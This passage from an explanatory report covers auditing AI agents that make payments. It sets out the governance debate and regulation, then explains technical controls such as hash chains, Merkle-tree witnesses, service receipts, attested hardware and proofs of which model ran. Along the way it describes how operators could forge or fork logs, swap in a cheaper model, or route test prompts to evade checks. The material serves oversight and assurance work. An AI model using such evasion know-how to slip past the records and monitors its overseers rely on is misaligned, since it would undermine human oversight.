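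The manufacturer and its insurer can't use the Commission's powers. They have only the rights in the manufacturer's contract with its vendor, so that contract should specify what an auditor may see after a wrong payment. It could require the vendor to hand over its stored records of that payment, identify the model version that ran, and let the auditor question the engineers who investigated. A vendor that rents its model can promise the last two only as far as its contract with the model's developer allows.

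## The case for internal control and voluntary assurance

Contract terms like these help after something has gone wrong. On an ordinary day, nobody outside the manufacturer watches its procurement agent, and some people think the law shouldn't require anyone to. They think a company should control its own agents and buy outside assurance when a customer, insurer or investor asks for it. Donald Trump put this bluntly in September 2026, when he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

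A more careful version of the argument is that insiders know more about the business than an auditor does and can act sooner. The manufacturer's buyer had heard about the price rise from the supplier, whereas an auditor would have to piece it together from emails. If the agent starts paying invoices twice on a Monday, staff who check the bank account daily can switch it off on Tuesday. An auditor who comes once a year may not discover the fault until ten months later.

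The manufacturer has a good reason to check its agent's work, since its own money is at risk. It can also match the checks to the risk, for example by having a person approve every change of bank details while the agent files delivery notes unsupervised. A law written for all agents could hardly specify the right level of supervision for every business.

Compulsory audits might also lock in poor methods, because a law passed now would require companies to buy a service that its suppliers are still defining. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the most advanced systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside an AI company should see or how they should report, and no settled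 way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

### What an audit costs a small firm

Suppose an outside examination of a payment agent costs $50,000 a year. A wholesaler with 20 employees pays $2 million of invoices a year through its agent and loses 0.3% of that, or $6,000, to the agent's mistakes. Even an examination that prevented every loss would cost the wholesaler $44,000 more than it saved. A company that pays $400 million a year and loses the same percentage loses $1.2 million, so even a $150,000 examination would pay for itself if it prevented an eighth of the losses.

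Some people who want stricter rules for auditors accept this point. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and that expectations should match the risks.

The size of a firm is a poor measure of risk, though. Say the wholesaler's agent can also read an aerospace customer's confidential designs, and each year there is a 3% chance of a leak that would cost the customer $5 million. The customer's expected annual loss is $150,000. An examination that halved the chance of a leak would save the customer $75,000, which is more than the examination costs. But if the wholesaler has only $500,000 in assets, it can't pay for a $5 million leak whatever its contract says, and its own expected loss is at most $15,000. The arguments from cost and from liability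 therefore conflict, because the firms least able to afford an audit are often also the least deterred by liability.

Supporters of voluntary assurance answer that the customer can ask for the examination and pay for part of it. An aerospace company with a purchasing department can do that, but someone who doesn't know the agent holds their data can't.

### Dashboards and better-behaved models

Nian and colleagues respond to two further arguments for leaving companies alone. One is that companies already have observability tools. These may be nearly enough for the manufacturer's own engineers, who can ask the buyer in person when an approval is missing, but the insurer can't do that. Even insiders may find gaps, because links between an agent's steps may be missing, according to a survey of 17 such tools that Nian and colleagues cite.

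The other argument is that models will improve, and better-aligned agents should make fewer bad payments, leaving less to audit. Nian and colleagues reply that many failures start outside the model, in changing tools, external services and human approvals. If a fraudster edits a supplier's bank details in the master file, even a perfectly aligned agent will pay the fraudster. They also cite research suggesting that training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over poorly to agents, because the harm depends on whether the user authorised the action. The same instruction to pay $8,000 to a certain account is routine if the buyer approved it but may be theft otherwise.

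They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable inside a system that keeps poor records. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much auditing is worth paying for. If better models cut the manufacturer's wrong payments from 60 a year to six, the manufacturer could sensibly spend less on looking for them. An insurer would still need some evidence that the improvement was real, because the claim that a model is now well aligned usually comes from the company selling it.

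### What the law asks of ordinary companies

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in listed areas, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery.

The list includes agents that screen job applicants but not agents that pay suppliers. The manufacturer could still bring its procurement agent under the rules by accident. The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the agent might be covered if the manufacturer used the agent's platform to score buyers on how they handle exceptions.

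For a hiring agent, the main articles on records and oversight work as follows. (The Act calls the vendor a "provider".)

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor its operation.
- **Article 14:** the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, and override or stop it.
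- **Article 19:** the vendor must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26:** the deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, give competent people the job of oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months.
- **Article 43:** the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market.

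Even the EU relies on internal control for most high-risk AI. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, vendors carry out the conformity assessment themselves for hiring, credit scoring and most of the other listed areas. The vendor compares its quality management and technical documents with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. An outside body must take part for biometric systems if the vendor has not fully applied recognised European standards, and for products whose own safety laws already require an outside examination. Authorities can ask for documents and logs later, so the vendor's assessment is not necessarily final.

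The logging rules are also looser than an auditor would like. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't require a hiring agent's log to show who approved a rejection or to be tamper-evident. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, but an auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year may find that a company has already deleted everything from before July.

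The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Britain relies on guidance. Its 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logging that makes a system auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit doesn't specify how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves. A colleague from another team might qualify as independent. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) focuses on assessors. It includes plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for AI assurance and an £11 million innovation fund, but doesn't oblige any company to hire an assessor.

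Several proposals in the U.S. Congress address the verification or evaluation of AI, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The subtitle is in the part of the draft on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so it is aimed at the companies that develop them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals that would each set up government evaluations of frontier models, one of which, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

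| Measure | Whom it concerns | Status in December 2026 | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Vendors and deployers in listed areas such as hiring, and makers of some regulated products | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually not before sale |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model developers, including frontier developers | In force | The European Commission can demand access |
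| UK risk toolkit | Public bodies | Guidance | Recommends testers from outside the project team |
| UK assurance roadmap | Mainly firms that sell AI assurance | Government policy | No |
| White House accord | Six large AI companies | Voluntary | Yes, but only by promise |
| Federal US proposals | Mainly frontier developers | Not enacted | Depends on the proposal |

None of these measures requires an outsider to check the manufacturer's procurement agent. The company must still obey accounting, contract and data-protection law, and a few local rules go further for particular uses, such as New York City's law requiring audits of hiring tools. But for an agent that pays invoices, assurance is already voluntary in practice.

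### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which signed for its AI business, xAI) agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

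1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

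Companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, and the structure is sensible. But the accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, and its text accepts that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

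The accord gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

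Desai raises the more basic objection that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope with it and publish a favourable report.

Desai has an interest here, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The objection still seems right, because the accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures, and Mascellino's account of its terms includes no definition of independence.

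A workable definition was available eleven days before the signing, when more than 100 researchers and others put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that have other significant business with those companies, or whose pay depends on their findings. It also requires evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

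At least one signatory, Anthropic, has its own test of independence. It thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so whether it would satisfy the forum's stricter condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. The accord doesn't require either company to publish that.

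The government also keeps some of its own evaluation work secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a separate framework for evaluating models, and had no plans to publish it. Unless that changes, a customer who hears that a model did well under the framework won't know what the result means.

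The accord affects the manufacturer only indirectly. If its vendor rents a model from one of the six companies, an outside auditor may eventually examine the safeguards around that model. Nobody has promised to examine the vendor's platform, the agent's permissions or the approval log. Microsoft, which sells both Copilot and a tool for building agents, has not signed the accord.

### What companies do when left to themselves

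If internal control works as well as its supporters believe, companies that give agents more power should also watch them more closely. The latest large survey, published by EY (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics on 3 December, suggests that many don't. It covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Agents could make or approve material business decisions in 41% of their organisations. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Even if all of that 6% also let agents make such decisions, at least 35% of the organisations give agents this authority without the full set of controls.

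The 6% figure probably makes matters look worse than they are. A company with excellent controls over its one payment agent, but none over a dozen agents that draft meeting notes, would not count toward it. EY also reports that 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or repair. This result is hard to interpret because internal control is meant to lead to intervention. The number of problems that nobody noticed would be more informative, but a survey can't measure it.

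EY's main finding is that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report greater savings. If controls save money, companies have a financial reason to adopt them and there is less need for a law. But well-run companies may be better at both connecting their controls and saving money, and the savings are the respondents' own estimates.

A smaller EY (2026) survey, published in September, gives a better view of how internal rules work under pressure. It covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Among the 91% that were piloting or using agents, 47% said someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. The sample is small, so the true share could easily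 be seven points higher or lower, but even 40% would be a lot for large companies with lawyers and internal auditors.

The same survey contains the best evidence for assurance. Of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely says the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Companies may review their riskiest projects first, which would raise that figure, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the people running a project already know what is wrong with it.

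Executives may not know which controls they need, either. In 2025, EY asked 975 of them to identify the appropriate controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were correct, and the engineers who run the controls might have scored higher, but executives approve the budgets. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 senior business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

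EY and Grant Thornton both sell audit and advisory services, so they benefit when executives worry about their companies' controls. They also chose the survey questions and the headlines. But respondents had little reason to invent embarrassing answers, so executives who said their company had bypassed its own rules were probably telling the truth. The surveys are stronger evidence that companies bypass their rules than that controls increase savings.

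In theory, voluntary assurance should spread without legal pressure. The safest vendor publishes its test results, buyers grow suspicious of vendors that don't, and the next safest vendor publishes too, until only the worst stay silent. This had not happened by the end of 2025, when most products in the AI Agent Index had no public information about third-party testing. Several vendors have since earned AIUC-1 certificates, so the situation may have improved. But the process stalls if buyers can't tell a demanding test from an easy one, and announcements like KPMG's don't help them because they leave out the number of failures.

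Insurers could get voluntary assurance started. If an insurer charged a manufacturer more for using an agent without readable test results, the agent's vendor would have a reason to publish them, and no legislature would have to decide what the tests should be. The insurer could also exempt a 20-person wholesaler from the extra charge until its agent gained access to another company's designs.

Job applicants can't set terms in this way. When the EU's rules for hiring agents take effect in December 2027, applicants will usually have to rely on the vendor's own assessment.

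## Whether records can be put beyond the vendor's power to alter or invent

A vendor that assesses its own agent usually also keeps the records behind the assessment. Cryptography and protected hardware can limit what the vendor can do to those records. The simplest techniques stop only a careless employee. Stronger ones stop the vendor from changing existing records, and a few make it hard to record something that never happened, but these stronger techniques need more people to cooperate.

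Suppose the valve payment had gone differently and left these eight records:

1. The agent read the invoice.
2. It queried the purchasing system for the order.
3. It queried the warehouse system for the receipt.
4. It sent the price difference to the buyer.
5. Nobody replied within two days, so the request timed out.
6. The agent checked the payment limit.
7. It paid $8,000.
8. It posted the payment to the accounts.

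The payment broke the manufacturer's approval rule. Before the auditor arrives, somebody wants record 5 to show that the buyer approved.

In a plain log, anyone who can edit the database can change one record without altering the others. The only protection is a list of who may edit the log, and the vendor or the deployer controls that list.

### Hash chains and signatures

In a hash chain, each record contains a hash of the record before it, so record 6 contains the hash of record 5. If an employee rewrites record 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 6, and anyone who recomputes the hashes can find the mismatch.

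But the employee can repair the chain. Putting the new hash into record 6 changes record 6, so record 7 needs a new hash too, and so does record 8. Computing a hash requires no secret, so rewriting all four records takes a fraction of a second. A hash chain stops a careful insider only if somebody else kept a copy of a later hash, such as an auditor who noted the hash of record 8 last week.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. The simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes, so these results are a poor guide to what a determined insider could do.

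With digital signatures, an employee without the private key can't produce a valid new record 5, and anyone with the matching public key can check the old one. The protection depends on who holds the private key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format in which signatures are optional and use the agent's own key. The company that runs the agent can normally use that key, so it could rewrite records 5 to 8 and sign them again. But if the manufacturer had saved the original signed record 5, it could show both versions, and the vendor would find it hard to deny having signed them.

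Some products instead use a keyed hash, which looks similar but gives an outsider less assurance. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a prototype gateway for agents, uses keyed hashes for its receipts. Checking a keyed hash requires the same secret as making one, so an auditor must either rely on the gateway to check the receipts or hold a secret that would let the auditor forge them.

The company that runs a log can add hash chains and signatures without anyone else's cooperation. This makes them easy to adopt, but it also means outsiders may have nothing to compare the log with.

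### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A Merkle tree condenses a whole log into one hash. The platform hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For the eight records, with h56 standing for the combined hash of h5 and h6, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes | Changes if somebody rewrites record 5 |
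|---|---|---|
| Single records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h5 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h56 |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 | h5678 |
| Root | h12345678 | h12345678 |

Rewriting record 5 changes four of the fifteen hashes, including the root. If the platform sent the root to an outside witness just after the payment, the vendor can still rebuild its own tree, but the new root won't match the one the witness holds.

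The auditor can confirm that record 5 belongs to the original log without seeing the other seven records. The vendor supplies record 5 and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes record 5 and combines the result with h6 to get h56. The auditor then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h5678 with h1234 to get a root. If this root equals the witness's root, record 5 is unchanged.

This proof of inclusion contains one hash for each level below the root, because at each level the auditor lacks only the hash of the neighbouring branch. Doubling the log adds one level, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

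The log's root changes with each addition, so the witness also has to check that the vendor only added records. When a ninth record arrives, the new root is the hash of the old root and h9 together. The witness already has the old root, so it needs only h9 to confirm that the first eight records are unchanged. For other log sizes, this consistency proof takes a few more hashes.

Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring web certificates, has worked like this since 2013. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a recognised authority, but an authority might wrongly issue a fraudster a certificate for a bank's site. The bank can search public Merkle logs for certificates for its site that it never requested.

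The witness is necessary because the vendor could keep two trees. It could give the manufacturer's engineers the root of a tree in which record 5 shows the timeout, and give the auditor the root of another in which record 5 shows an approval. Both trees pass every internal check, so neither reader will notice unless they compare roots. A witness prevents this by signing only one root for each log size, and readers accept only roots that it signed. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the hash chain and the Merkle tree detected none of ten forked logs, but comparison with roots stored externally exposed all ten. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise concludes that when the operator runs an append-only log, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

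A vendor can still alter records it hasn't yet committed. Agent Flight Recorder writes a root to a public blockchain after each batch of events, so larger batches give the vendor more time to make changes. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave a gap of 100 seconds between commitments. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that committing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its accounts there. Batches of ten would shorten the gap to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

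Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain because the parties to a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. But the manufacturer, its vendor and its insurer already have contracts and could name a witness in them. The researchers accept that a time-stamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler in such cases. A blockchain makes more sense for two companies whose agents dealt with each other before any person did.

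The vendor has to send roots promptly, and somebody has to notice if they arrive late. The witness holds no records, so if the vendor loses the log, the root proves only that a log once existed. The manufacturer should also require regular copies of the records, stored somewhere the vendor can't delete them.

### Receipts from the service that the agent called

Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish between tampering with a record after it has been committed and fabricating it beforehand. Merkle trees address only tampering. If the vendor's platform had written "approved by the buyer" into record 5 at the outset, the witness would have helped preserve a false record.

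One answer is for somebody else to write the record. Under Figuera's proposal for receipts, the payment would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives its agent a token, which is a signed digital permission. The token contains the manufacturer's public encryption key, and the signature stops the agent or vendor from substituting a different key.
2. The agent presents the token when it asks the bank to pay $8,000.
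3. The bank checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the manufacturer can read it, signs it with the bank's own key, and sends it to a public Merkle log that has outside witnesses.
6. The manufacturer later searches the log for receipts linked to its token, checks the proof of inclusion and the bank's signature, and decrypts them.

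Receipts take very little computing time. On a laptop, creating one took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, so the manufacturer could check 100,000 in about half a minute. These times exclude network delay.

A receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the manufacturer needs the original payment instruction to confirm the amount. If the vendor withholds the only copy, the receipt still shows that a payment request succeeded and when, but the manufacturer has to get the amount from its bank statement.

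Receipts require the cooperation of every service whose evidence matters, and Figuera concedes that none issues them yet. If the bank took part but the email provider didn't, the manufacturer would have a receipt for record 7 but nothing about the unanswered request in records 4 and 5. Nor would the receipts show whether the agent had also emailed a price list to a competitor. A missing receipt is informative only if the service has promised to issue one for every call.

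Full participation wouldn't close every gap either. A service could collude with the vendor and sign a false receipt. The log's operator could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that owners download the whole log, use several logs, or require the operator to sign a statement that its answer is complete.

Figuera compares the design with seven others and credits none of them with having the receiving service sign. That seems unfair to Signet, because by Figuera's own description, Signet's tool servers sign their responses with their own keys. Most of the others sign on infrastructure that the agent's operator controls.

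Deployers don't have to wait for banks to adopt a new protocol. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example, with invented records, of a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent keeps one log, an authorisation server records each permission a person grants, and a mail gateway records each delivery. For one email, the server logged an employee's approval of a particular recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery of that attachment to that recipient four seconds later. The vendor couldn't invent that approval by editing the agent's log alone. The manufacturer could record buyers' approvals in the same way, but the insurer would then have to trust the manufacturer, because it runs the authorisation server.

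### Running the agent in protected hardware

Attested execution can help with events inside the vendor's platform that receipts don't cover, such as the timeout in record 5. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the hardware, and Intel, AMD and Arm have each designed versions of it. The processor runs a program in encrypted memory that the machine's administrator can't read. It also hashes the code as the program loads and signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker.

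Suppose the vendor runs its approval step and its log writer in such hardware and publishes their source code. The auditor can then build the program from that source and check its hash against the signed statement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this idea to safety filters. An open-source wrapper runs the developer's private agent and passes its inputs and outputs through the filter. Each response comes with a signed statement that covers the wrapper's code and a hash of the input and response. Users can therefore confirm that the filter ran, even though they can't see the agent.

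For the valve payment, such a statement would prove that a genuine chip loaded the published code and that this code wrote record 5. An administrator could no longer insert an approval by changing the program. But somebody still has to read the code and judge whether it handles timeouts properly. The hardware also can't check whether the inputs are true. If an employee logs in as the buyer and clicks "approve", the program will correctly record and sign a false approval. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly says that digital identities issued to running software authenticate "the container and not the content".

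A buyer should also ask what the statement covers, because one that covers only the log writer would not show which model ran. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the graphics processor, the coordinating software, the agent's code, the model and the user's input. Zhou adds that an attested agent can still be dangerous if it acquires new tools that its credentials don't cover.

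Attackers can sometimes defeat the hardware itself by recovering secrets through side channels, such as small differences in timing or power use. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its statements. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a design for verifiable records of agents' actions, cites a 2024 review of weaknesses in SGX, one of Intel's versions of this hardware. The risk is greater when the vendor is the suspect, because it may have physical control of the machine.

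The software that checks the statements can also have faults. An auditor normally sends a random number with each request so that the vendor can't reuse a statement from before it changed the code. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in this kind of check in an open-source project for verifying attestations.

Attested execution requires the vendor to run its software on suitable machines and disclose the code, at least to an auditor. It also relies on the chip's maker to vouch for the chip's keys, and on the model's supplier if the attestation is to cover a rented model. The vendor could still delete a record after the hardware signed it, so the log also needs an outside witness.

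### Proving which model ran

The vendor also claims that the version now running is the version it tested. If it rents its model from another company, it may be unable to confirm this itself. A cryptographic proof of inference offers a way to check without special hardware. The model's provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without the weights. According to *NanoZK* (2026), such proofs expose a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, runs the right one at lower numerical precision to save money, or returns a stored answer.

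Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs of inference took too much computation to be practical for anything but small models. The zkLLM system handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in 2024, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that another system needed 526 seconds for a 16-token input to GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model.

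Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles the largest model of the group, Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion, for each token.

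| System | Largest model in these figures | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| System in the 2025 figure | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| System in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 0.8 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens on 32 processor threads |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor |
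| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one graphics processor |

The hardware differs, and so does what each proof covers. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only the one new token that follows the 1,024. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices used to generate it.

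Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The cost may be tolerable. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove with Sable, so if the manufacturer handles 50,000 invoices a year with five such requests each, proving all of them would cost $16,000. But the proofs would fill about 35 terabytes, and checking them would keep one processor core busy for 55 days, so the auditor would do better to request proofs for a random sample.

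Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary inference gives slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original 32-billion-parameter model at only 86.3% of positions. The differences may be mostly harmless, since similar versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. Even so, the manufacturer would need to test its agent on the version the vendor proves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to prove replies from ordinary commercial services without this conversion.

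Vendors with secret weights can't use Sable as it stands, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but a provider could then commit to weights that make most of the computation trivial. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) notes that a verifier accepts a proof if *some* weights match the commitment and produce the reply. Anyone can check an open model's commitment by recomputing it from the published weights, but for a closed model the auditor should test the model behind the commitment, then check that later proofs refer to the same commitment.

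Even a perfect proof covers only the step from prompt to reply. It can't show that the invoice in the prompt was the one the supplier sent, or that the platform carried out the tool call in the reply.

### Cheaper checks on the model

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a sample of recorded requests and compare the results. Zhou gives a formula for how much this proves. Suppose the vendor used a different model for a share ε of requests, and a rerun would expose each one. The chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the auditor is willing to be fooled with probability α, the undetected share can be at most

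ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 100 clean checks and α = 5%, the vendor could still have used another model for about 3% of requests, or more than 7,000 of the manufacturer's 250,000. A thousand clean checks would lower that maximum to 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the same model gives the same answer twice. Zhou found that this consistency varied 5.8-fold across nine models from seven providers. *DiFR* (2025) reduces the problem by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. It needed no more than 300 tokens to reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit precision, and it added no overhead for the provider. The method requires the provider to share the seed and the auditor to have a trusted copy of the model.

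*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a compromise in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zkLLM proof. But each check covers only a small part of the computation.

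Customers can also test for a substituted model without the provider's help, by sending prompts and studying the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some of these providers may have compressed or misconfigured the model rather than swapped it, but the customers weren't getting the model they had tested. The paper proposes using the distribution of one-token answers to trivial prompts as a fingerprint.

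These tests vary in power. In data reported in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from its 4-bit version, but it did little better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tested a more elaborate audit method by substituting smaller models for larger ones, but left out mixture-of-experts models because the larger versions cost too much to run.

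A provider that recognises the test prompts could send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. The manufacturer may also be unable to send its own prompts if it reaches the model only through the vendor's procurement platform. Still, taking a fingerprint in spring and repeating the test each month costs very little and might catch a careless substitution.

### Prototypes and draft standards

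Three of the prototypes for protecting agents' records show how differently designers answer the question of who should write them:

| Prototype | Who writes the record | What an outsider holds | Median time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Software run by the agent's operator | Roots on a public blockchain | 0.05 milliseconds per event |
| Zhang's kernel | Trusted software on the owner's machine | Nothing yet, though the kernel can export roots | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action |
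| Figuera's receipts | The service that the agent calls | Encrypted receipts in a public log | 0.45 milliseconds per receipt |

All three add less delay than the Aegis gate, but the delays were measured in laboratory tests. Agent Flight Recorder was tested mainly on simulated events, plus 38 events from real coding agents, and the test of Figuera's receipts used a mock public log.

Agent Flight Recorder is probably the most practical of the three for the manufacturer's insurer today, because it needs no cooperation from banks and gives outsiders something to check. Its structured records also helped investigators in a simulated attack. A text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records by field returned only the relevant one. The operator can still feed the recorder false events.

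Vendors may also say that their logs follow an IETF specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit an individual draft, and submission implies no endorsement. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) are both individual drafts, and both state that they should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif's draft was set to expire on 29 September 2026, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's on 19 November.

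The two drafts would help the manufacturer to different degrees. Sharif's format stores hashes of a tool call's details and forbids storing the raw data in the log, so an auditor would need a separate copy of the payment instruction to learn the amount. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would have the user, the agent and the outside service each keep records, linked by a shared identifier. They treat attestation and public logging as separate options, since attestation supports a record's authenticity while a public log shows that it existed at a certain time. Their draft is closer to what an insurer needs, though it depends on outside services taking part.

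AIMS, a draft on identity and permissions for agents, has advanced further in the standards process. Otsuka and colleagues described it in April 2026 as an individual submission, and by September an IETF working group had adopted it, though it is still a draft. It requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient. A payment log could apparently meet that minimum without naming the payee.

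*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists two components that are already finished: RFC 9334, a general design for attestation published in 2023, and RFC 9711, a format for attestation claims that became a proposed standard in 2025. Neither specifies what an agent's log should contain. A buyer told that a product is "IETF-compliant" should ask for the document's number and status.

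### Wrong actions and missing records

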